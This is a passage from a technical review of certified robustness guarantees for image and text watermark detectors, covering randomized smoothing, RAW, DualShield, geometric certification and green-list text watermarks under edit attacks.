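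The certificates don't explain the good result for JPEG. A perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 0.32, spread evenly over one of these images, changes each brightness value by less than half a step, while compression at quality 20 changes the image far more. Smoothing evidently helps against some changes much larger than those it provably withstands, but only testing can show which ones.

In the white-box attack, the attacker knows the decoder and uses its gradients to work out how to change each brightness value to bring the decoded bits closer to a chosen target. To remove a watermark, the attacker picks a random target string. About half of its bits match the true watermark, so the two-sided detector doesn't flag the result.

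An adaptive version of this attack also accounts for the smoothing. At each step, the attacker makes 100 noisy copies, finds the one with the median bitwise accuracy and follows its gradient. An attack that averaged the gradients of all 100 copies might be stronger, because a single copy's gradient can point in an unhelpful direction.

The smoothed detector made fewer errors than the ordinary one against both versions once the perturbations were large enough. With small perturbations, both detectors had error rates close to zero. These low rates don't show how close the certified rates are to the worst case, since the ordinary detector did equally well without a certificate.

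The fourth attack, the query attack described earlier, needed larger perturbations to fool the smoothed detector than the ordinary one with the same number of queries. To forge a watermark, the attacker starts from a watermarked image and gradually makes it more like the target photograph while checking that the detector still flags it. At the usual threshold of 0.83, this worked against the ordinary detector but failed against the smoothed one.

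Jiang and colleagues take the failure as further evidence of robustness. The failure is surprising, though, because the attack starts from an image the detector should already flag. Perhaps the smoothed detector missed some of the starting images, but Jiang and colleagues don't discuss this. To compare the two detectors anyway, they lowered the threshold to 0.63, or 19 matching bits. If each bit independently has a 50% chance of matching, a two-sided detector with this threshold flags a fifth of unaltered photographs, so no provider would use it.

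*AI-generated Image Detection* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applies the median method to StegaStamp, another watermark based on neural networks. Four of the five people who introduced the certified rates also worked on this paper, which compares four watermark detectors with five trace detectors. The watermark detectors did better on unaltered images, after common edits and under deliberate attacks. These are measured results, so they don't show how many images the smoothed version of StegaStamp could certify. Guo and colleagues write that smoothing guarantees an unchanged result for any perturbation within a limit, but this limit differs between images and can be zero.

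### RAW: choosing the false negative rate in advance

Jiang and colleagues fix the threshold and then calculate the certified rates. In RAW, the watermark by Xian and colleagues, the provider instead chooses an acceptable false negative rate α and a perturbation limit γ, and the method finds a suitable threshold.

RAW adds one learned pattern to the pixels of an image and another to its frequencies. The smoothed detector averages the classifier's score over noisy copies of the image and converts the average to a z-score, so an average of 0.5 becomes 0 and an average of 0.977 becomes 2. A perturbation of norm γ can change the converted score by at most γ/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

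The method for choosing a threshold comes from conformal prediction, which uses a sample of known cases to limit the error rate on new ones:

1. Compute the converted scores of *n* watermarked images.
2. Find the score *q* that only a small share of them fall below. This share is α minus a correction for the limited sample.
3. Set the threshold to *q* − γ/σ.

An attack within the limit can lower a score by at most γ/σ, so it can only push an image below the threshold if the image scored below *q* before the attack. New watermarked images from the same source do so with probability at most α. In formulas, the threshold τ satisfies

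$$\hat F\!\left(\tau + \frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\right) = \alpha - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where F̂ gives the share of the *n* scores at or below a value, and δ is the probability that the sample is so unrepresentative that the guarantee fails. The preprint by Xian and colleagues has a minus sign in front of γ/σ. This would raise the threshold instead of lowering it, and the guarantee would no longer follow. The final version has the correct sign.

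α is in effect an upper limit on the CFNR at R = γ, although Xian and colleagues call the error a false positive. Unlike a CFNR calculated from 1,000 test images, α allows for sampling error and applies to future images of the same kind.

The sampling correction can require a very large sample. The table shows the false negative rates that Xian and colleagues measured for four values of α, and how many images the formula requires for 95% confidence:

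| Chosen limit α | Measured false negative rate | Images needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.42% | about 74,000 |
| 1% | 0.89% | about 18,000 |
| 5% | 4.3% | 738 |
| 10% | 9.5% | 185 |

The classifier was trained on 500 images per dataset. If the threshold had also been chosen using 500 images, the correction would have been 6.1 percentage points. No threshold would then have satisfied the formula for the three smallest values of α, and the measured rate for α = 10% should have been about 4% rather than 9.5%. The experiment must have used many more images to choose the threshold, or a smaller correction.

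A less wasteful method is for the provider to set *q* to the lowest score among 598 watermarked images. Then, with 95% confidence, at most 0.5% of new watermarked images will score below *q*. The 598 images must not come from the classifier's training set, because a classifier tends to score its training images higher than new ones, which would make *q* too high. The description of RAW doesn't separate the training images from those used to set the threshold.

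A more serious problem is that the experiment limited perturbations to γ = 0.001. The smallest possible change to an ordinary image file, one brightness step in a single value, has a norm of 1/255, or about 0.004, so the tested guarantee does not cover any change to such a file.

Raising γ to 0.1 would cover some real changes, but with σ = 0.05 it would lower the threshold by 2 standard deviations of a normal distribution. If nearly all watermarked images had an average score of at least 0.977, the detector would have to flag every image with an average score of 0.5 or more.

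### The error that RAW leaves open

RAW's guarantee doesn't limit how many unwatermarked images the detector flags. A detector that flags everything would satisfy it for every α and γ.

The ordinary detection results suggest that false positives could be common. Xian and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.98 on unaltered images. If the scores of watermarked and unwatermarked images are normally distributed with equal standard deviations, their means are 2.9 standard deviations apart. A threshold that misses 0.5% of watermarked images would then flag 37% of unwatermarked ones, and one that misses 10% would flag 5%. These figures are only illustrative, since the actual scores may be distributed differently.

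A provider could also use the method to limit false positives, by choosing a threshold that few unwatermarked images reach and raising it by γ/σ. One threshold can limit both errors only if the score that nearly all watermarked images exceed is at least 2γ/σ higher than the score that nearly all unwatermarked images stay below. For γ = 0.1 and σ = 0.05, the gap must be at least 4, such as that between average scores of 0.023 and 0.977.

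Limiting only one error can be reasonable if the other does little harm. Hashmi and colleagues limit the share of generated images that their system certifies as authentic. An attacker can still alter a real photograph so that the system does not certify it, but this only leaves the photograph unlabelled. RAW's uncontrolled error is worse because someone's own photograph is labelled as generated.

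*Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (2026) reports that a watermark's actual false positive rate can exceed 40% when the advertised rate is 1%, so a provider cannot simply rely on the advertised rate.

### DualShield: certified matching of known images

A platform can also recognize generated images by storing their perceptual hashes, which are short codes that stay similar when an image changes slightly. It compares the hash of an uploaded image with the stored hashes and reports a match if they are close enough. A false negative is an altered copy that fails to match, and a false positive is an unrelated image that matches.

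Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Double Down on Defense*, add two protections to existing hashes and call the combination DualShield. The first protection is randomized smoothing, in which the platform adds noise to the stored image and the upload, compares their hashes, repeats this many times and takes a majority vote. The second protection, hardening, slightly alters the image before publication so that copies of it match more reliably.

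They report the share of true pairs that match and provably continue to match under any perturbation within a given limit. Subtracting this from 100% gives the equivalent of a CFNR. The table shows it for eight hashes at R = 0.2, based on 300 pairs each:

| Hash | Uncertified with smoothing only | Uncertified with smoothing and hardening | Unrelated pairs that match with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralHash | 48.7% | 0% | 0% |
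| SSCD | 31.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SimDINO | 31.0% | 0% | 0% |
| ViT2Hash | 13.7% | 0% | 0% |
| DINOHash | 11.3% | 0% | 0% |
| HybridHash | 7.3% | 0% | 0.3% |
| C-PDNA | 0% | 0% | 5.7% |
| C-PDQ | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Hardening made all 300 pairs certifiable at this limit. This result is still compatible with a true rate of uncertifiable pairs of up to 1.2%.

The two hashes that didn't need hardening also had the most false matches. C-PDQ matched every unrelated pair, even without DualShield. A hash that matches everything is easy to certify against evasion, but it doesn't distinguish known images from others.

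The mean certified radius with both protections was 0.2993 for seven of the hashes and 0.2987 for NeuralHash. The values are similar because, with 5,000 noisy comparisons, σ = 0.1 and 99.9% confidence, the method can't certify a radius above 0.2993, even if every comparison gives a match. We therefore can't tell from these radii which hash is most robust, and more comparisons would probably increase them.

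Sun and colleagues also attacked the hashes with perturbations whose norms were over 130 times the certified radius. An attacker who knew the hash and the defence evaded the unprotected hashes 98.6% of the time on average. With both protections, the attacker's average success rate was 0.09% at a norm of 40, 4.6% at 90 and 30.8% at 180. The researchers acknowledge that stronger attacks might succeed more often.

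Hardening can visibly change an image. The average SSIM between original and hardened images was only 0.70 for DINOHash and 0.73 for HybridHash. For SSCD, hardening also increased the share of ordinary edits that prevented a match, from 0.5% to 23.6%, mainly because of cropping and rotation, which the certificates don't cover.

Sun and colleagues measured how many of 2,000 unrelated pairs falsely matched, but didn't certify any of them against forgery. They could have used the same method, because the proof applies to whichever answer wins the vote. C-PDQ's CFPR would have been 100% at every R, since all its unrelated pairs match even without an attack.

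## What a limit on perturbation size covers and leaves out

The certified error rates of Jiang and colleagues cover every perturbation smaller than R, and R can't exceed 0.32 with 10,000 noisy copies. The usefulness of this guarantee depends on which changes to an image are that small.

### What a norm of 0.32 looks like

Each test image has 49,152 brightness values. An ℓ2 norm of 0.32, spread evenly, changes each value by 0.37 of the 255 steps between black and white, which is too small a change to see. Ordinary image files store only whole steps, so an attacker who wants to save the result would have to change only about one value in seven, each by a single step.

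These figures and the earlier ones in brightness steps assume that pixel values run from 0 to 1. Jiang and colleagues don't state their scale, and some image software uses −1 to 1. On that scale, 0.32 would equal a change of only 0.18 of a step in every value, or of one full step in one value out of 30.

Ordinary JPEG compression changes an image by much more than the limit. JPEG divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the amount of each pattern. The coarsest pattern is the block's average brightness. The standard settings round this average to a multiple of two brightness steps at quality 50, which produces a norm of about 0.5 over the whole image, and to a multiple of five steps at quality 20, which produces a norm of about 1.25. Rounding the finer patterns and the colours adds more.

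Researchers often report the size of a change as PSNR, a measure in decibels that is higher for smaller changes. For these images it converts to a norm as follows:

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{49{,}152}\cdot 10^{-\mathrm{PSNR}/20}$$

A norm of 0.32 corresponds to 57 decibels. Zhang and colleagues, who also used 128-by-128-pixel images, measured 32.8 decibels between original photographs and the HiDDeN-watermarked versions, which corresponds to a norm of about 5. The watermark therefore changes the image about 16 times as much as the largest attack the guarantee could cover.

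| Change to a 128 × 128 colour image | ℓ2 norm | Multiple of 0.32 |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding every value to a whole step | 0.25 | 0.8 |
| JPEG at quality 50, block averages only | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| JPEG at quality 20, block averages only | 1.25 | 4 |
| Brightening every value by two steps | 1.7 | 5 |
| Adding a HiDDeN watermark | 5 | 16 |
| Moving a black-and-white edge by one pixel | 19.6 | 61 |

On a scale from −1 to 1, all these norms would double and the limit would stay at 0.32.

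### Why a norm is a poor measure of what people notice

The last row of the table refers to an image whose left half is black and whose right half is white. If the edge moves by one pixel, 128 pixels turn from black to white. Each pixel has three color values, so the norm of the change is √384, or 19.6. Nobody would notice the shift without comparing the two versions closely. It would fit within 0.32 only if the two halves differed by at most about four brightness steps. A photograph has many edges, and a rotation of one degree moves the pixels near its sides by about one pixel, so even a slight rotation usually has a large norm.

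The norm can also understate how visible a change is. If an attacker concentrates the whole 0.32 in one pixel, all three of its values can change by 47 steps, which may be visible as a dot on a plain background. A change with the same norm spread over the whole image is invisible.

The norm isn't defined for some edits. A cropped image has fewer pixels than the original, so there is no pixel-by-pixel difference to measure. If the detector first enlarges the crop to the original size, nearly everything in the picture moves, and the norm is usually far above the limit.

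Attackers can also run the image through another model to produce a new version of the same picture. A copy that matches the original to 30 decibels is at a distance of 7 from it, which is outside the guarantee. Zhang and colleagues write that such attacks often fail to remove the watermark unless they visibly degrade the image. The detector may therefore still find the watermark, but only a test can show whether it does.

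### Are such guarantees too small to matter?

A critic could object that no attacker has a reason to stay within the perturbation limit R that certified error rates assume. In much of the research on fooling image classifiers, the attacker wants a change that nobody can see. Someone removing a watermark needs only a picture that still looks good, and the audience has no original to compare it with. Such an attacker can crop the picture, compress it and brighten it slightly, and each of these edits is likely to exceed the limit. *TSS* (Li, Weber and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar point about image classifiers. Attacks that rotate an image or change its contrast have large norms, so guarantees based on norms don't cover them.

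One reply is that the guarantee holds for every attack within the limit, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. In *DeformRS*, Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2021) concede that some of the distortions they certify may be imperceptible, but answer that real attacks can be imperceptible too. This is a good reason to certify classifiers, which are known to fail under tiny changes. It is a weaker reason to certify the watermark that Jiang and colleagues tested, because their small perturbations hardly ever fooled the ordinary detector either, so the certificate may mostly exclude attacks that would have failed anyway.

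Certified rates also make detectors easier to compare, because a certified rate at a given R doesn't depend on how hard the tester tried to break the detector, as a measured error rate does. The comparison is fair if both detectors use the same images, number of noisy copies and confidence level. Even then, the detector with the lower certified rate isn't necessarily better at withstanding crops or rotations.

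The third reply is that smoothing also helps against changes much larger than R. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, it helped against JPEG compression. Li and colleagues trained and smoothed classifiers against a combination of blur, brightness, contrast and shifts, then tested them on images with simulated fog, snow, frost and other damage. On small images, these classifiers did better than both undefended ones and AugMix, a leading training method for such damage. On larger photographs, they did better than undefended classifiers but worse than AugMix. These results are good reasons to use smoothing, but they come from tests, so they don't extend the guarantee.

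The critic is right about attackers who are willing to edit the picture, because a low certified false negative rate at R = 0.32 is no evidence that a watermark survives ordinary editing. The guarantee is more useful against an attacker who must keep the image almost identical pixel by pixel, for example because another program will compare it with the original.

### Certifying brightness, rotation and scaling

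A guarantee can cover much larger changes if the attacker has fewer choices. Li and colleagues still use a vote on altered copies, but to certify changes in brightness, for example, they make each copy lighter or darker by a random amount instead of adding separate noise to every value.

Suppose the random amount has a standard deviation of 0.2 and 99% of the copies pass. The usual formula gives a radius of 0.2 × 2.33, or 0.47, measured here as a change in brightness. If we ignore values cut off at black or white, an attacker can't change the result by brightening or darkening the whole image by less than 0.47. In a 128 by 128 image, a change of 0.47 has an ℓ2 norm of about 100. The guarantee can be this large because the attacker chooses one brightness change instead of a separate change for each of the image's 49,152 color values.

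The proof works because two changes in brightness add up to one. If the attacker brightens the image by 0.1 and the detector brightens a copy by another 0.2, the result is the same as brightening the original by 0.3. So the attack only shifts the bell curve of random amounts, as in ordinary smoothing. Li and colleagues call a change "resolvable" if applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once with a different setting. Blur and shifts by whole pixels also qualify, if the software fills the gap at the edge by reflecting the image.

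Rotating an image twice by 15 degrees gives a slightly different result from rotating it once by 30 degrees. After each rotation, the pixels no longer line up with the grid, so the software has to estimate new values from neighbouring ones, which is called interpolation.

Li and colleagues solve this by using small ℓ2 guarantees as stepping stones:

1. Rotate the image to many closely spaced angles α₁, α₂ and so on within the range to be certified.
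2. Use ordinary noise to find a certified ℓ2 radius for each rotated image, and let R be the smallest.
3. Prove that an image rotated to any angle in between is less than R away from one of the images in step 1.

With φ(x, α) for image x rotated by α, and S for the range of angles, the third step requires

$$\max_{\alpha \in S}\ \min_i\ \|\varphi(x,\alpha)-\varphi(x,\alpha_i)\|_2 < R$$

The computer can't check every angle, so it checks closely spaced ones and uses a bound on how fast the image can change between them. For small images, Li and colleagues used 556 angles in the first step and another 200 points in each gap. They handle scaling the same way. Certification took up to about 200 seconds per small image, and usually between 200 and 2,000 seconds per ImageNet photograph.

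They certified the following shares of ImageNet photographs, each 224 by 224 pixels:

| Changes covered | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|
| Brightness by up to 40% | 70.0% |
| Shift by up to 100 pixels | 50.0% |
| Rotation by up to 30° | 30.4% |
| Scaling by up to 30% | 26.4% |
| Rotation by up to 30°, brightness by up to 20% and added noise with a norm of up to 0.05 | 26.6% |

The guarantees for rotation and scaling come with a large loss of accuracy. An undefended classifier got 74.4% of unaltered photographs right. Under the strongest scaling attack that Li and colleagues tried, it still got 49.8% right, while the certified classifier got 36.4%. Only the certified classifier has a proven minimum accuracy, which is 26.4%.

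Each guarantee covers only the changes in its row. The guarantee for rotation alone does not cover an attacker who rotates a photograph and then adds a little noise. The last row allows for some noise, but noise with a norm of 0.05, spread evenly, changes each value in these larger photographs by only about a thirtieth of a brightness step.

### Certifying a watermark against two kinds of change

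Zhang and colleagues apply both kinds of smoothing to watermarks. One version of their detector adds noise to the brightness values. The other slightly distorts each copy by moving its pixels, following a theorem from Alfarra and colleagues. A pixel at horizontal position *i* and vertical position *j* moves by

$$(a i + b j + e,\ \ c i + d j + f)$$

Six numbers control the whole distortion, which can shift, rotate, scale or slant the image, or combine these changes. For each copy, the detector draws all six from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. It flags the image if most copies pass. The certified radius is again σΦ⁻¹(*p*), but it now limits the norm of the attacker's six numbers.

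Across two datasets and two watermarks, StegaStamp and HiDDeN, the average certified accuracy was 99.57% for brightness changes and 98.77% for distortions. Zhang and colleagues give no radius for these averages. They seem to count every watermarked image that the detector flags with a certified radius above zero, however small. Only StegaStamp on COCO photographs was below 100%. The table shows its results next to the largest radius that 100,000 copies can certify:

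| Type of noise | σ | Certified accuracy at any radius above 0 | Largest possible radius | Equivalent change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.10 | 96.6% | 0.38 | 0.4 steps per value |
| Brightness | 0.25 | 98.8% | 0.95 | 1.1 steps per value |
| Brightness | 0.50 | 99.4% | 1.91 | 2.2 steps per value |
| Distortion | 0.01 | 94.6% | 0.038 | shift by 2.4 pixels |
| Distortion | 0.02 | 94.8% | 0.076 | shift by 4.9 pixels |
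| Distortion | 0.03 | 95.8% | 0.114 | shift by 7.3 pixels |

The last column assumes brightness values from 0 to 1 and, as in the work of Alfarra and colleagues, positions from −1 to 1. A radius of 0.114 would also cover a rotation of 4.6 degrees or an enlargement of 8%, but not all of these changes at once. Zhang and colleagues also plot certified accuracy against the radius, and the accuracy for HiDDeN stays at 100% across a range of radii.

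More noise allows a larger radius, but the watermark also has to be stronger to survive the noise. At σ = 0.5, the StegaStamp watermark on COCO photographs had a norm of about 22, more than ten times the largest certifiable attack. The similarity (SSIM) between original and watermarked images was 0.72, down from 0.93 with ordinary training.

The guarantee for distortions also has a gap, because the theorem assumes that the software adds the attacker's six numbers to the detector's random ones before computing any new pixels. In practice, the attacker distorts the image and saves it, and the detector then distorts the saved file. As the rotation example shows, two steps don't give quite the same image as one. The difference may be small for slight distortions, but the theorem doesn't limit it. Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a different kind of attacker from Li and colleagues.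 For rotations of up to 10 degrees on CIFAR-10 images, they report a certified accuracy of 91.8%, while Li and colleagues, who account for interpolation, certified 70.6%.

Neither version covers an attacker who changes brightness values and moves pixels in the same image. Zhang and colleagues tested this combination with StegaStamp on 100 altered images. The certified detectors recognized all of them, a detector trained with common distortions recognized 10%, and one with ordinary training recognized none. The result is encouraging, but again it only measures detection under the particular changes tested.

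### Robust training can make forgery easier

As mentioned earlier, an attacker can forge a watermark by adding its pattern to another photograph, and robust training can make this easier. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the attacker got the pattern by subtracting the original photograph from its watermarked version. The researchers measured how many bits the decoder read correctly from the forged image when the attacker had only one watermarked image:

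| Training | StegaStamp, COCO | StegaStamp, CelebA | HiDDeN, COCO | HiDDeN, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.9% | 83.3% | 53.3% | 55.2% |
| With common distortions | 95.4% | 100% | 62.9% | 68.9% |
| With brightness noise, σ = 0.1 | 79.8% | 98.0% | 62.9% | 74.5% |
| With brightness noise, σ = 0.5 | 95.1% | 87.7% | 62.4% | 60.2% |

Guessing would get 50% of the bits right. The effect is large for StegaStamp and smaller for HiDDeN. When the attacker averaged the patterns of 30 images, most of HiDDeN's increases shrank to a few percentage points. The effect may arise partly because robust training makes the watermark stronger. For StegaStamp on COCO photographs, the norm of the pattern rose from about 6 with ordinary training to almost 10 at σ = 0.1.

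That is about 25 times the largest radius the detector can certify at this noise level, so a certificate against forgery doesn't cover this attack.

In these tests the attacker knew the original photograph, which is rarely true in practice. When Zhang and colleagues had the attacker estimate the original instead, the forged bit accuracy for StegaStamp with brightness noise fell from 91–97% to 66–72%. They report no such figure for ordinary training, so it is unclear how much robust training helps a realistic forger. Their training penalty against forgery helped somewhat, lowering the average forged bit accuracy with brightness noise from 76.8% to 69.5% across both watermarks and datasets.

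### Why more pixels don't give a larger guarantee

Widening the guarantee for brightness changes is hard because images have so many values. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine et al., 2020) explains this with a classifier that sums all *d* values of an image and compares the total with a threshold.

Independent noise partly cancels when the values are added, so the standard deviation of the noise in the sum is only σ√*d*. An attacker who raises every value by ε raises the sum by ε*d*. A shift of three standard deviations therefore requires an ε of only 3σ/√*d*, which shrinks as the number of values in the image grows.

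The ℓ2 norm of this attack is ε√*d*, or 3σ, whatever the number of values *d*. Kumar and colleagues therefore note that the ℓ2 guarantee doesn't shrink as *d* grows. However, the guaranteed change per value shrinks in proportion to 1/√*d*. In a colour image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, a norm of 0.32 spread evenly changes each value by about a twentieth of a brightness step. Averaging neighbouring pixels to allow more noise, as described earlier, only makes up for this loss.

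Other kinds of noise don't solve the problem. Kumar and colleagues prove an upper limit on the size of change that a guarantee can cover, for a family of noise that includes uniform, Laplace and bell-curve noise. With 49,152 values, a standard deviation of 0.1 and 0.07% of copies failing, the limit is about 1.2 steps in every value, compared with the 0.37 steps that bell-curve noise guarantees.

Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, write that the ℓ2 guarantee shrinks in proportion to 1/√*d*, which seems to contradict Kumar and colleagues. The paper's upper limit on the radius is roughly 5/√*d* times the norm of the noise. If σ stays the same, that norm grows in proportion to √*d*, so the factors of √*d* cancel and the limit stays near 5σ. The paper's graph shows the guarantee shrinking under the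 assumption that σ itself falls as 1/√*d*.

The method they propose can still increase the radius. Dual smoothing splits an image into two smaller ones by taking the pixels on one diagonal of every 2 by 2 block for the first and those on the other diagonal for the second. A separate classifier examines noisy copies of each half, and the method adds their votes. If the correct answer wins with probability *p*₁ in one half and *p*₂ in the other, the certified radius for the full image is

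$$R = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2}}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)+\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right)$$

When the two probabilities are equal, this radius is √2 times the ordinary one. With σ = 0.1 and a probability of 99% in both halves, it is 0.33 instead of 0.23. The attacker has to overcome the combined vote, and the smallest perturbation that does so is divided equally between the halves. Two perturbations of norm 0.23 that affect different pixels have a combined norm of 0.33.

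The gain depends on how well each classifier performs on half the pixels. Xia and colleagues rely on neighbouring pixels in photographs being similar. With a program that removes noise before classification, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 rose from 57.8% to 67.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 46.2% to 53.4% on ImageNet, with each method at its best noise level.

The even wider gap at a radius of 2 overstates the improvement. Dual smoothing certified 21% of ImageNet photographs at that radius after standard training with noise. Ordinary smoothing certified none, because 100,000 copies at the highest noise level tested, σ = 0.5, can't certify a radius above 1.91. Cohen and colleagues had already certified 19% at a radius of 2 with ordinary smoothing by using more noise.

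Xia and colleagues tested dual smoothing on image classifiers, and a watermark detector might benefit less. Suppose the watermark spreads faint evidence evenly over all pixels and the detector adds it up. Half the pixels contain half the evidence, but the noise in their sum falls only by a factor of √2. Φ⁻¹(*p*) therefore falls by a factor of √2 in each half, which exactly cancels the gain in the formula. Dual smoothing would still raise the largest radius that 10,000 copies of each half can certify, from 0.32 to about 0.45, but only images that the decoder can read almost perfectly from each half alone would reach it.

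## Guarantees for text: counting edits and keeping a key secret

Text has no brightness values to subtract, so a limit on how much it changes has to be a number of edits. The edit distance between two texts is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Researchers count edits to either whole words or tokens, which are the words and word fragments a language model produces one at a time.

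### A watermark that counts green tokens

*Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* (Zhao, Ananth and colleagues, 2023) studies a watermark simple enough for direct calculation. A secret key randomly splits the model's vocabulary into a green list and a red list, which stay the same for every text. Before the model chooses each token, the generator adds a constant δ to the scores of all green tokens. With δ = 2, the value used in the paper's main experiments, a 50% chance of a green token rises to 88%. The boost makes little difference when one token is already almost certain to come next, so the actual share of green tokens is usually below 88%.

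The detector needs only the text and the key. It counts the green tokens *g* among the *n* tokens of the text and computes

$$z = \frac{g - \gamma n}{\sqrt{n\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

where γ is the share of the vocabulary that is green. If the tokens of an unwatermarked text are green independently with probability γ, the z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds its average. The detector flags the text if *z* is above a threshold.

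Suppose a watermarked text has 200 tokens, half the vocabulary is green, and the detection threshold is 4. If 150 tokens are green, the score is 50/√50, or 7.07. The detector flags any text of this length with at least 129 green tokens. Each substitution removes at most one green token, so at least 129 remain after any 21 substitutions. With 22, an attacker who knows which tokens are green can reduce the count to 128 and the score to 3.96.

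To forge a watermark, an attacker replaces red tokens with green ones. A human text with 100 green tokens has at most 128 after any 28 substitutions, so it stays unflagged. Raising the threshold to 6, the value Zhao and colleagues suggest, would lower the removal margin from 21 substitutions to 7 and raise the forgery margin from 28 to 42.

The published theorem gives a margin of 34 edits for the watermarked text, which is too high. The proof leaves out the factor √(γ(1−γ)) when converting a change in the count into a change in the score. With the factor restored, the formula gives 17 edits, which is safe but lower than the margin from counting directly.

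An insertion or deletion also changes the length of the text, and with it the number of green tokens the detector requires:

| Edits used | Needed to hide the watermark | Needed to forge it |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutions only | 22 | 29 |
| Insertions only | 39 | 66 |
| Deletions only | 52 | 50 |

A substitution does the most damage per edit, so the margins of 21 and 28 hold for any mixture of edits.

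These margins depend on the lists being fixed. In an earlier watermark by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, each token's green list depends on the token before it, so a substitution can also turn the next token red. With that watermark, detection of the example text would be guaranteed only up to 10 substitutions. *Detecting Post-generation Edits to Watermarked LLM Outputs via Combinatorial Watermarking* (2025) analyses detection based on windows of *w* tokens, where one edit can spoil up to *w* windows.

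Longer texts survive more edits. If 75% of the tokens are green and the threshold is 4, the detector misses a text of 50 tokens even without an attack. A text of 100 tokens survives any 4 edits, and one of 1,000 tokens survives any 186. The European code of practice requires watermarks on texts longer than 200 tokens, according to *Watermarking* (2026), so the example is about as long as the shortest texts that the code covers. *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (2026) proves that a more elaborate, theoretical watermark also survives arbitrary edits, up to a small constant fraction of the text's length.

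### From counts to error rates

To get the equivalents of the CFNR and CFPR, a provider counts the green tokens in every test text and works out how many edits each one survives. Suppose five watermarked texts of 200 tokens have 165, 150, 141, 133 and 126 green tokens, and five human texts have 88, 95, 100, 106 and 117. With a threshold of 4, the rates are:

| Limit on edits (R) | CFNR | CFPR |
|---|---|---|
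| 0 | 20% | 0% |
| 10 | 40% | 0% |
| 20 | 60% | 20% |
| 30 | 80% | 60% |

These certified rates equal the worst-case rates, because the most damaging edits are known. Every uncertified text is vulnerable to an attacker who has the lists and accepts clumsy wording. The calculation also applies to the ordinary detector and needs no noisy copies or confidence level.

Zhao and colleagues report only measured error rates, but one certified result follows from them. They tested texts of 200 tokens at thresholds of 6 and 7, which require 143 and 150 green tokens. A text that has at least 150 can lose seven and still pass the lower threshold. The share of texts missed at a threshold of 7 is therefore the CFNR for a threshold of 6 and a limit of seven edits:

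| Generator | Dataset | Missed without edits | CFNR for 7 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | OpenGen | 5.7% | 16.8% |
| OPT-1.3B | OpenGen | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| LLaMA-7B | OpenGen | 2.6% | 8.9% |
| GPT2-XL | LFQA | 5.2% | 11.1% |
| OPT-1.3B | LFQA | 0% | 0.3% |
| LLaMA-7B | LFQA | 2.4% | 5.8% |

OpenGen contains continuations of Wikipedia passages, and LFQA contains answers to questions from Reddit. The detector flagged no unwatermarked text at either threshold. The CFPR for seven edits can't be calculated from the paper, which doesn't give the share of human texts that pass a threshold of about 5.

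### Why a paraphrase exceeds the limit

Someone who asks another language model to reword a 200-token text can easily change 100 tokens while keeping the meaning. The guarantee covers only 21 edits, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that edit distance is a poor measure of such an attack.

The watermark may still survive, because a paraphraser who doesn't know the lists picks some green tokens by chance. If half the replacements are green, replacing 100 randomly chosen tokens in the example lowers the count by 25 on average. An attacker who knows the lists can do the same with 25 substitutions.

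At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector caught all unaltered watermarked texts from LLaMA-7B. After ChatGPT had paraphrased them, it caught 86.6% on OpenGen and 44.2% on LFQA. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found that paraphrasing by GPT-5 mini weakened a different watermark, and that longer texts recovered some of the signal. These measurements are weak evidence of how well detection works against a paraphraser who tries many versions and keeps the one with the lowest score.

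### Smoothing by deleting words

Counting works because each token makes a fixed contribution to the score. In a neural detector, changing one word can affect the result unpredictably. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, obtain a guarantee for any text classifier by smoothing it with random deletions instead of the Gaussian noise used for images:

1. Make many copies of the text and delete each word in each copy with probability *p*, for example 90%.
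2. Run the classifier on the words that remain in each copy.
3. Return the most common answer.

Suppose an attacker substitutes R words. With probability *p*ᴿ, a copy has lost all R of those words, and then it doesn't matter whether it came from the original or the altered text. If a share μ of the original's copies gave the correct answer, at least μ − (1 − *p*ᴿ) of all copies are correct and have lost those words. The altered text has at least as many correct copies, so with two possible answers the result can't change if

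$$\mu - 1 + p^{R} > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

With *p* = 0.9, a text is certified for three edits if 80% of the copies are correct, and for five if 95% are. The maximum is six, when all copies are correct. The same limits hold for mixtures of insertions, deletions and substitutions. If an attacker can only delete words, the guarantee is much stronger and covers 21 deletions when 95% of the copies are correct.

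The median certified radius was two words for news topics and film reviews, six for spam and for unreliable news, and eight for satirical news. The two medians of six came from a deletion rate of 90%, where six is the maximum radius, so at least half of those texts reached the maximum. Smoothing lowered accuracy on unaltered texts by 0.2 to 5.2 percentage points.

Long texts often remain recognizable after more deletions than short ones. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) therefore increases the deletion rate with length, so that about the same number of words remain. This complicates the proof, because an attacker who inserts or deletes words also changes the deletion rate. The method checks every combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions up to the edit limit. A variant, AdaptDel+, searches for the best deletion rate for each range of lengths.

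| Task | Average length in words | CERT-ED | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 134 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| Film reviews | 231 | 2.35 | 2.86 | 2.77 |
| Spam | 228 | 5.03 | 6.25 | 12.35 |
| Unreliable news | 270 | 4.94 | 5.65 | 10.69 |

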